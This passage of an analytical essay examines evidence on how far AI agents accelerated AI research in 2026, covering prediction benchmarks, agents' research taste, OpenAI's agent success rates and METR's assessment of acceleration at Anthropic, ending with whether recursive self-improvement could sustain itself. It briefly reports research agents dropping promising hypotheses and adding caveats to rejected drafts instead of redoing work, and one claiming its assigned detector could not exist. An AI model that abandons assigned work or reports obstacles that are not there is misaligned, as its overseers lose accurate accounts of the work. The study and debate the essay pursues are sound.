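A real laboratory should expect lower accuracy. Bansal and colleagues had half of the changes designed to make the score worse, and telling harmful changes from helpful ones is easier than ranking ideas that are all meant to help. The contests are also public, so the models may have read about what worked in them. Accuracy varied widely between contests, with an R² of 0.94 for Opus 5.5 on one and 0.39 on another. The study had no human forecasters for comparison.

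For large changes, all five models predicted less change than occurred, which the study describes as underestimation. But anyone who is unsure should make predictions closer to the average. The study's figures imply that a researcher who picks ideas by their predicted gain should expect, on average, about 80% of the gain Opus 5.5 predicts (0.49 divided by the fitted slope of 0.61).

Records of earlier experiments can improve the predictions. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records of experiments that used 171,862 hours on H100 chips. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the results of further changes to the same systems. Giving the model earlier records from the same system raised the average rank correlation between its predictions and the results from 0.51 to 0.77. A correlation of 1 would mean that it ranked every change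 correctly. In a comparison of 13 models on one system, the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them.

The records also led to better choices. When the model had to pick three of 16 candidates, having the records cut the loss from missing the best one by 58% on average. When an agent could run only 24 experiments on a small language model, the best improvement it found was 15.8% larger with the records. But a laboratory has to run the experiments that produce the records first. The prediction test on that same small model used 320 earlier experiments, about 13 times as many as the agent was allowed to run. A company that has kept its old results, including the failures, already has such records.

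### Choosing a whole series of experiments

Researchers also have to learn from one result before they choose the next experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill separately from coding. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 does the programming. Each of the eight tasks allows 40 hours on one H100. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and limits, but without AI help in choosing experiments, and the best human attempt at each task was the baseline.

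If a model reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours instead of 40, its compute multiplier is 2x. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3x (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for human runs. These results are the most direct evidence that AI's choice of experiments can save compute.

However, the multiplier can make small leads look large because it always counts the weaker run's full 40 hours. Suppose two runs are identical for 20 hours, then one stops improving and the other gains a little. The run that kept improving gets a multiplier of 2x, although it was never faster. This may partly explain why the multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, while final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months.

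The tasks also provide a quick and accurate score, which research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored gains smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

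Models have improved more slowly at predicting individual results. On 1,173 experiments from these runs, the best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of repeating the last score and the maximum that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of that gap only around October 2030.

### Two research questions without a score

The agents in the weak-to-strong study also had a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the study mentioned earlier that ended with two rejections, tested an agent without a score to improve. It used the central questions of two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect that new data differ from what a model for tabular data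 can handle. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its own use of the model and a separate GPU budget. The researchers who wrote the original submissions then reviewed the results.

The agents did all the research engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in to patch a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the original authors scored the two papers only 2 and 1 out of 6.

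The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that the detector it was supposed to build couldn't exist. When automated reviewers rejected the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

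Rejecting good ideas too early can cancel most of the benefit of choosing well. In the opening example, 20 well-chosen tests find five good ideas only if they detect every good idea tested. If weak tests miss half of them, the laboratory finds 2.5 on average, barely more than it would find by choosing ideas at random and testing them properly.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They have released the reviews and other materials for others to check. When they repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, most of the failures recurred, although the new agent found a realistic dataset and spent its whole budget in just over two days.

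Agents also struggle to rank their own ideas. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose and rank small experiments based on recent papers, then had other agents run all 415. AI judges rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. A model's top-ranked experiment was the one the judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the model had written down first did about as well as using its ranking. The agents knew that every experiment would be run, so they had little reason to rank carefully, and no humans judged or competed. The result is still consistent with the growing backlog, since the models produced plenty of worthwhile experiments but gave little help in choosing between them.

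### A skill that comes late, or a step that stays human?

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be one more ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. AI systems have improved rapidly on both the next-step test and TasteVal. *The Novelty Bottleneck* instead assumes in its model that judgment remains a series of human decisions that limits everything else. Kanke cites a METR assessment from early 2026 that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. That finding reflects what the companies had chosen to delegate by then, and agents may have been capable of more.

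Results for one model suggest that each reading applies to a different part of judgment. In TasteVal, Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84x, close to that of the best human expert. When Kirgis and colleagues gave the same model open questions, the reviewers rejected its work outright. Choosing the next experiment on a fixed problem with a clear score therefore seems to be a different skill from deciding what would answer a question or when to start again. Models may learn the first skill long before the second.

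If people make all the decisions in the hypothetical research cycle, which takes them 15 hours, the speedup is limited to 6.7x, as before. If agents choose the experiments and people spend only five hours choosing problems and judging directions, the limit rises to 20x.

Whether models also learn to choose good research directions may depend on how well a machine can recognise good research. A small experiment gives a result within hours, so a model can practise on thousands of them, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable automated judge of research quality could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. The automated reviewers in their study rejected the agents' drafts, but both papers were bad, so the rejections don't show whether the reviewers can recognise quality or reject nearly everything.

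Incremental work may also be enough to speed up AI progress, as Anthropic argues. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the literature in the 540 model submissions they classified, but the human experts' submissions had none either. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the open-ended skills they tested may not be what limits progress. They plan to repeat their test with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. If those models also fail on open questions while their TasteVal scores keep rising, that would support the view that judgment on open questions will stay human for longer.

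## OpenAI's 2026 measurements: which research steps agents relieve

Benchmark designers and outside researchers chose the tasks in those tests, whereas OpenAI's staff choose what to give an agent. The company has published two reports on the results. The first, from September 2026, covers January to mid-August. The second, which Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) dates to November 18, extends several measurements to October. OpenAI produced all the figures from its own internal data, and it uses "researcher" for everyone in its research organisation, including staff who build infrastructure or manage projects.

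### How OpenAI estimates success

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It counted only tasks whose outcome the judging agent could determine, and grouped them by the estimated time a person would have needed. Leaving out the uncertain cases may raise the success rates if agents do better on tasks with a clear result.

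OpenAI's November report gives the following rates for agents working alone.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents do more with some human help. According to the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which agents succeeded. This is how OpenAI could announce an "automated research intern" that month even though agents working alone still failed at most half-day tasks. The intern works under human direction and can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days.

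The models may not have improved as much as the table suggests. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that part of the rise could come from changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at 70% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate rises from 25% to 45% even though the agents haven't improved. Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI found in September that the use of agents for monitoring and technical help had grown especially quickly, and agents are unusually good at both. But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the overall rate.

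### Which steps agents can do alone

OpenAI's November summary gives the rates for monitoring, launching and inference code. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates for communication, analysis and infrastructure. The rates for technical questions and training environments come from a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

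| Work | Success rate of agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Coding agents do worst at writing code and better at monitoring runs. One likely reason is that monitoring mostly means reading numbers and logs, and a mistaken report doesn't damage the run. To launch a run, an agent has to get every setting right, and inference code has to be fast and work inside a large existing system. The rates don't separate tasks by length, so monitoring may also look easier because its tasks are shorter.

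A high success rate at monitoring runs doesn't necessarily save much time, because watching a healthy three-day run doesn't make it finish sooner. Monitoring helps when, for example, a run crashes at 2 a.m. and would otherwise sit idle until someone looks at 9, though finding the cause is a separate problem. Agents are much less reliable at launching runs and at improving inference code, which affects how long an experiment takes when the model generates a lot of output.

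The reports show the clearest relief in technical support. Finance.ua's *OpenAI розкрила, скільки її дослідники витрачають на ШІ-агентів для програмування* reports that researchers' daily requests to specialists on other teams for help getting experiments to work have more than halved since January. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. Attendance at several teams' help sessions also fell, and one team stopped holding them. This evidence is fairly strong because it records what researchers did and doesn't depend on an AI judge.

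Fewer questions also mean shorter waits for those who still ask a person. In the simple queue model used for code review, if a support team can answer ten questions a day and receives eight, people wait an average of half a day for an answer. If it receives only four, the average falls to a sixth of a day.

OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. But the company's compute grew significantly over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. The figure also measures only throughput. TechRadar reports something closer to latency for one kind of work: testing experimental tools now takes researchers a day instead of several.

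### Naam's 15 minutes

In September, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam took a sceptical view of the evidence in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*. He reads OpenAI's chart as showing that the length of task agents complete with 80% reliability stayed near 15 minutes from January to July. He estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

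High reliability matters most when nobody checks the work. If an agent has to complete ten tasks in a row and succeeds at each 80% of the time, it gets through all ten only 11% of the time. A researcher who checks every result can benefit from a much less reliable agent. Suppose a task would take her three hours, briefing the agent and checking its work takes half an hour, and she does the task herself whenever the agent fails. With a success rate of p, her average time in hours is

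0.5 + 3(1 − p)

At 23% this is 2.8 hours, a speedup of only 1.07x. At 46% it is 2.1 hours (1.4x), and at 80% it is 1.1 hours (2.7x). So the rise from March to October could help her a lot even if agents were no more reliable on short tasks. The example assumes she always notices a failure, but TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, which would reduce the gain.

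The November success rates allow a rough test of Naam's reading. A common assumption is that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line each time the task gets twice as long:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂(t)

Here t is the task length, and a and b are constants to fit. Treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the midpoints on a logarithmic scale) gives these estimates:

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October |
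|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The task length at 50% success grew 2.6-fold, but the length at 80% hardly changed and is close to Naam's figure. This is possible because success rates in October fell less steeply with task length. However, the 80% estimates are uncertain because they extend a line through only two points to much shorter tasks. If the October rates were 48% and 33% instead of 46% and 35%, the 80% length would be 34 minutes. With 44% and 37%, it would be less than 4 minutes. The November rates show clear progress on longer tasks, but they don't refute Naam's claim about reliability.

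Naam responds to the new data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that the 80% length at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than implied by either the AI 2027 scenario, which describes a rapid takeoff, or extrapolations of METR's measurements. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can score, while real work is messier. That is a good argument against using benchmark trends to predict when agents will work unattended. It doesn't show that agents give researchers little help now, and Naam calls their real-world abilities impressive. OpenAI's rates may also overstate agents' abilities in the way he describes, since its September method left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

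### What researchers would give up

OpenAI also asked research staff what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its headcount. According to the Russian article, 101 people responded.

People were willing to give up a smaller share of their chips than of their colleagues, which suggests that compute is the scarcer input. The formula from the dispute over compute can turn the answers into a rough estimate. Take the case without a ceiling (ρ = 0), in which a team's pace is K^α L^(1−α), and let agents multiply that pace by u. If the median respondent would be equally fast with agents and 70% of the compute, or with agents and 60% of the staff, as with everything except the agents, then

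u × 0.7^α = 1 and u × 0.6^(1−α) = 1

The solution is α = 0.59 and u = 1.23. Compute would matter somewhat more than staff, with a weight between Davidson's one half and Ho and Whitfill's two thirds, and agents would make a team about 23% faster. Setting α to 0.5 instead gives a speedup of 1.2x from the compute answer and 1.3x from the headcount answer. These gains are modest given how quickly the use of agents has grown. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $162 worth of agents a day in July, according to Finance.ua, and $2,400 a day in October, according to OpenAI.

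But the calculation makes the answers look more precise than they are. Respondents didn't have to give up any chips or colleagues, and could only guess how they would manage without agents. Loyalty may have made some reluctant to give up teammates, in which case the headcount answer understates how much agents help them. A team with idle chips could give up 30% of its compute with little effect on its work, so a 30% answer from that team would imply a much smaller benefit from agents. The two medians may also come from people with quite different needs.

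Infobae reports that in a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred OpenAI's newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. The choice was hypothetical, and it compared the value of the help without considering its cost.

How people used chips that became available is better evidence. During the August restrictions on Astra, most of the freed chips went to other models, and OpenAI mentions reports of researchers finding new uses for them. The extra chips were evidently useful, but this doesn't show whether another chip would speed up research more than another agent or researcher would.

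### Who had the ideas

OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. That measure probably understates the agents' part in planning, because a one-sentence decision may take thousands of lines of code to carry out.

For the November report, researchers also said where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. Infobae reports that the pretraining researchers (who work on the main training run) credited people with all the central ideas in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers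 in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

These are recollections, and it's hard to say who had an idea that emerged in a long conversation. The change from one model to the next is still notable because it concerns deciding what to try, the step sceptics expect to stay human the longest. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long. Others complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that people must check closely before using it at a larger scale.

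### Did the models improve faster?

OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI measured a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two versions use different benchmarks, according to TechRadar, and the Russian article reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models score higher on its own version, so the 17% difference is weak evidence of faster progress. A better comparison would follow one company on one index before and after it adopted agents, as METR did at Anthropic.

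A yearly average could also hide a recent change. OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff until June 2026. If progress had averaged 14 points a year for twelve months and then been 1.5 times as fast for three, the fifteen-month average would be 15.4 points a year, only 10% higher. Some of the time agents save may also go to work that doesn't raise the score. OpenAI's documented effort on safety and alignment grew 77% between January and September, partly because existing researchers moved into it.

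Pretraining loss shows a sharper change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* describes a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that gives the company's loss figures for unseen text and code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that began producing major mathematical results. Improvement sped up steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes the speedup mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

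The timing supports that explanation. TheZvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began improving again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI released that model early in 2026, and its median researcher was still making only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year. Agents may have contributed more to the later models. But the loss covers only pretraining, differences in how models split text into tokens can distort comparisons, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

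## Anthropic's faster progress in 2026: AI or more compute?

METR's comparison at Anthropic followed eight months of argument over how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The argument began with the March 2026 staff poll, in which the median respondent claimed to produce around 4 times as much with AI as without it.

### Estimates from March to September

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold productivity gain would make Anthropic's AI models as valuable to it as having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including their meetings and thinking. The post's author considers a gain that large very unlikely.

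In April, Claude Mythos Preview brought an unusually large jump in capabilities, but Anthropic didn't attribute it to AI assistance. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying that the gains it could identify came from human research. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, who had only earlier and weaker models to help them. The company called this its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate in public. A larger training run was another possible cause. Claude Opus 4.7 then matched the trend from before Mythos Preview, which made the jump look like a single event.

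METR had already questioned an Anthropic staff survey in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). The report used the survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was small and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it.

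Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used the eightfold rise in merged code to estimate uplift, the factor by which AI raises a person's output. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025. Every economic model he tried then gave an uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone. He guessed that research as a whole would go twice as fast once uplift reached about 3.5x. The assumption about code quality is generous, and others at METR disagree with his modelling.

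*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public version of Anthropic's August risk report was more cautious than the private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the private report's indicators. It said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

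In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling due to AI, but according to TheZvi, it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x.

### The automation index

That month, Anthropic also began publishing an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at AL4 in 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the August work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

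These shares don't translate directly into speed. Suppose that AL4 work takes a tenth of the human time it used to, AL3 work takes half, and the remaining 10% takes as long as before. The same work would then need 45% of the human time, and each person would produce 2.2 times as much. But the index describes the work Anthropic does now. A tool that Claude builds in an afternoon counts as AI-led research even if nobody would have built it by hand, so a rising share can come with a much smaller gain in speed. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, based on Slack messages and other internal records.

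### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, draws on eleven weeks of access between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and data on training compute, headcount and the efficiency of its algorithms. METR also interviewed about 15 staff. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

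The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. METR knew when most Anthropic employees could start using an unreleased model, so it could place that model on the same timeline as the released ones.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval: 1.5x to 2.8x).

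Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x. This judgment also drew on unpublished evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledges that readers now have to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

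### How solid is the 1.9x?

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The answer also depends on which models are chosen and how the index converts test results into points.

| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest internal models | 1.7x |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9x |
| METR's analysis with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1x to 2.9x |
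| METR's analysis with other companies' models included | 1.4x |

The last estimate comes from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The range in the row above it is wide because capability has no natural unit. If a new model solves 20 more tasks than the last one, the size of that improvement depends on how much harder those 20 tasks are than the ones before. Assuming that the hardest tasks in a benchmark are close together in difficulty gives a smaller improvement than assuming they are far apart. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the data alone can't exclude an acceleration as small as 1.1x.

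A single jump is also hard to distinguish from a lasting change of pace. Suppose a company's models usually gain 10 points a year. If one breakthrough adds 9 more points, that year's gain is 19, an apparent acceleration of 1.9x, but the next year's gain is 10 again. Judging by released models alone, Mythos Preview could have been such a jump. The newer unreleased models make this less likely, because their scores stayed above the old trend and kept climbing. However, the record is still short, with only three models that finished training within about four months.

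METR lists other reasons why the figure could be wrong. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. The index also consists mostly of tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. But the index has at times understated growth in real-world effects, and some internal growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended.

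### How much of it was due to AI?

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. This applies to the pace at that time, not to the whole year's progress, since METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. That fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. The 80% is a subjective judgment, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the number.

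When causes multiply together, their shares add up to the total only on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and the other causes contribute a factor of 1.15. METR's central figures therefore imply that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is compatible with Anthropic's September finding that AI had not caused a sustained doubling, but it would not be if the estimate of the total were slightly higher.

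The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a large acceleration as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by TheZvi, thinks Anthropic has since crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

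Brinsa reports that one researcher said in an interview that coding up an idea once took a day or two, so some experiments were never tried. With AI's help, staff now test many more ideas. Staff described AI mainly as an assistant, with early signs of more independent contributions in some parts of training. Another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup, which would mean AI accounted for much less than 80% of it.

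METR was confident that Anthropic's training compute had not started to grow faster, so it couldn't explain why progress sped up. Training compute kept growing, and presumably continued to contribute to progress at its usual rate. The finding doesn't directly cover compute used for experiments.

METR reports only that it saw no evidence that experiment compute, training compute, data or the supply of better algorithms would be a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information arrived, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. The forecast also concerns a company that keeps acquiring chips, so it doesn't show how fast research would go if the supply of chips stopped growing, as in a software intelligence explosion.

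### Tadepalli's objection

Tadepalli, whose simulations of an intelligence explosion left out experiment compute, objects to crediting AI with the whole 80% and attributes part of it to additional chips. When agents make experiments easier to write, more experiments become worth running, so a company puts more chips into research.

He divides the credit using a model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is

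pace = L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, including what AI adds to it, and C is research compute. This is the case with no ceiling (ρ = 0) in the dispute between Forethought and Epoch AI, with slightly more weight on labour than Davidson gave it. If 55% of the gain is attributed to labour and 45% to compute, the 80% splits into about 44 percentage points for AI and 36 for compute.

The researcher's remark about skipped experiments supports the premise, and so does the formula, up to a point. If labour grows enough to double the pace, each additional chip also yields twice as much progress as before. That is a good reason to buy more chips for research or move them there from other uses, but only if the research budget grows. With a fixed budget, a company that follows this formula does best by spending 45% of it on compute however productive its researchers become, so better agents would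 not lead it to buy more chips.

The 44% and 36% also depend on the assumption that labour and research compute grew by the same factor. The table shows how the credit changes if they didn't. Each row produces the same 1.74-fold increase in pace. "Extra" means beyond what was needed to maintain the old pace.

| Extra research compute | Extra labour | Credit to AI | Credit to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
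| None | 2.7x | 80% | 0% |
| 1.25x | 2.3x | 66% | 14% |
| 1.5x | 2.0x | 54% | 26% |
| 1.74x | 1.74x | 44% | 36% |
| 2x | 1.6x | 35% | 45% |

Tadepalli's split, in the fourth row, implies that AI multiplied Anthropic's research labour by only 1.74, less than half of what staff had estimated in March. It also requires enough extra chips for Anthropic's experiment compute to have grown sixfold in the year, if it would otherwise have grown 3.5-fold, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for the industry.

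METR's finding about training compute is evidence against such a rise if experiment compute grows in step with training compute, as Whitfill and Wu assumed. In that case, the first row applies and AI accounts for the full 80%. Tadepalli could still be right if Anthropic moved chips to experiments from other uses, such as serving customers, or used most of its new chips for experiments. Without the redacted figures, outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

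Even with those figures, people could disagree about how to divide the credit, because the two estimates measure different things. In the fourth row, if Anthropic switched off its agents but kept every chip in research, the pace would fall by a factor of 1.36, which corresponds to Tadepalli's 44%. If the company then had too few experiments ready to run and moved the extra chips back to their old uses, the total drop would be a factor of 1.74, which corresponds to METR's 80%. The larger figure is the better measure of how much Anthropic's progress depends on AI. The smaller one is more relevant to a software intelligence explosion, in which better AI can't add chips.

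In practice, better AI helps pay for chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that higher revenue means more money for compute, and that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. Labour and compute also aren't fully separate, because AI agents run on chips that could have run experiments. According to Mint, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August.

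### What the staff estimates would imply

The same formula shows how much labour it would take to double the pace of software progress with no extra research compute:

L = 2^(1/0.55) = 3.5

This matches Kwa's guess. Not all the extra labour has to come from AI. If Anthropic had 1.5 times as many researchers as it needed to keep up its old pace, an AI uplift of 2.4x would be enough.

By October, staff were reporting much more than that. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The result depends on the weight given to compute.

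| Weight of compute | Labour needed to double the pace | Pace with 4x labour | Pace with 12x labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (Greenblatt) | 3.5x | 2.1x | 3.9x |
| 0.5 (Davidson) | 4x | 2.0x | 3.5x |
| 2/3 (Ho and Whitfill) | 8x | 1.6x | 2.3x |

With Greenblatt's weights, the October polls imply a pace of 3.9x, about twice METR's estimate. The simplest explanation for the gap is that the polls are wrong. METR treated them as very loose evidence, since respondents put little effort into their answers and may have compared themselves with an imagined colleague who has forgotten how to work without AI. Respondents may also have counted work they would never have done by hand.

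But the polls and METR's estimate don't measure the same thing, and the gap shrinks once that is taken into account. The formula covers only software progress, while the capabilities index also rises because of larger training runs, which had not sped up. Suppose that each contributed half of Anthropic's progress before October 2025. If software progress then became 3.9 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, overall progress would be

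0.5 × 3.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5

times as fast. If software had contributed only a third, the result would be 2.0x. Timing also matters. The models that METR measured in October were the product of research from earlier months, when staff had weaker AI to help them. An uplift of 6x, the figure for Mythos 5, gives software progress of 2.7x and overall progress of 1.8x, again assuming equal contributions.

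If experiment compute is harder to replace than in this formula, the gap shrinks further. With ρ = −0.4, the value closest to the manufacturing data, twelvefold labour gives a pace of 2.9x instead of 3.9x. METR's result therefore doesn't prove that staff were exaggerating, but it doesn't support the 12x figure either, because there are so many ways to close the gap.

Doubling total progress also takes more than the 3.5x increase in labour, because software is only part of total progress. If software contributes half of all progress and training compute grows as before, software progress has to become three times as fast to double the total. With Greenblatt's weights, that takes 7.4 times as much labour. If METR's result is read as a full doubling due to AI, then the labour uplift must be near 7.4x, experiment compute must have increased considerably, or software must contribute more than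 half of progress.

### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

A doubled pace could be as far as the acceleration goes, or better models could speed up research enough to make the next doubling come sooner. Cunningham and colleagues worked out in September what the second case requires. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In their basic model this happens when

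a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage by which research output changes when existing algorithms are already 1% better. In most fields a is well below 1, because good ideas become harder to find. Algorithms that are 1% better also make models c% more capable, and models that are 1% more capable raise research output by b%, so AI contributes b × c. If a + b × c is below 1, progress slows once the outside inputs stop growing.

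With invented values of 0.4 for a, 0.8 for b and 0.5 for c, the sum a + bc is 0.8 and the acceleration fades. Raising b above 1.2 would make the acceleration self-sustaining. A shortage of experiment compute would lower b.

Cunningham and colleagues then restate the condition in terms of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where each additional point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Using reported figures for engineers' uplift, they estimate that productivity has risen by about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Productivity doubles every 8 points at 9% and every 5 points at 15%. At the pace of 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured, those doublings would take about seven months and a little over four months, respectively.

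They call the calculation rough, and it relies on the kind of self-reports that METR distrusts. They also think the 9% has been rising lately. Reported uplift at Anthropic doubled between Mythos 5 and the October polls. That would exceed the threshold if the doubling took fewer than 5 points of progress and research productivity rose as much as personal output. But the formula above suggests that research productivity rises much less than personal output when experiment compute is fixed.

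METR's assessment doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic's training compute kept growing and the company kept hiring. Its models could improve twice as fast even if b × c were too small for the acceleration to continue without more compute and staff. The paper also warns that AI may improve quickly at narrow, measurable tasks without improving as much at the broader work that research needs, a weakness METR also sees in its index.

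Some observers still expect rapid progress to continue. TheZvi writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without people, less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's automation index and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The index had risen from under 1% to 26% in six months, but the remaining work probably includes the tasks hardest to hand over. Greenblatt, by contrast, had underestimated the speedup. According to TheZvi, he had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

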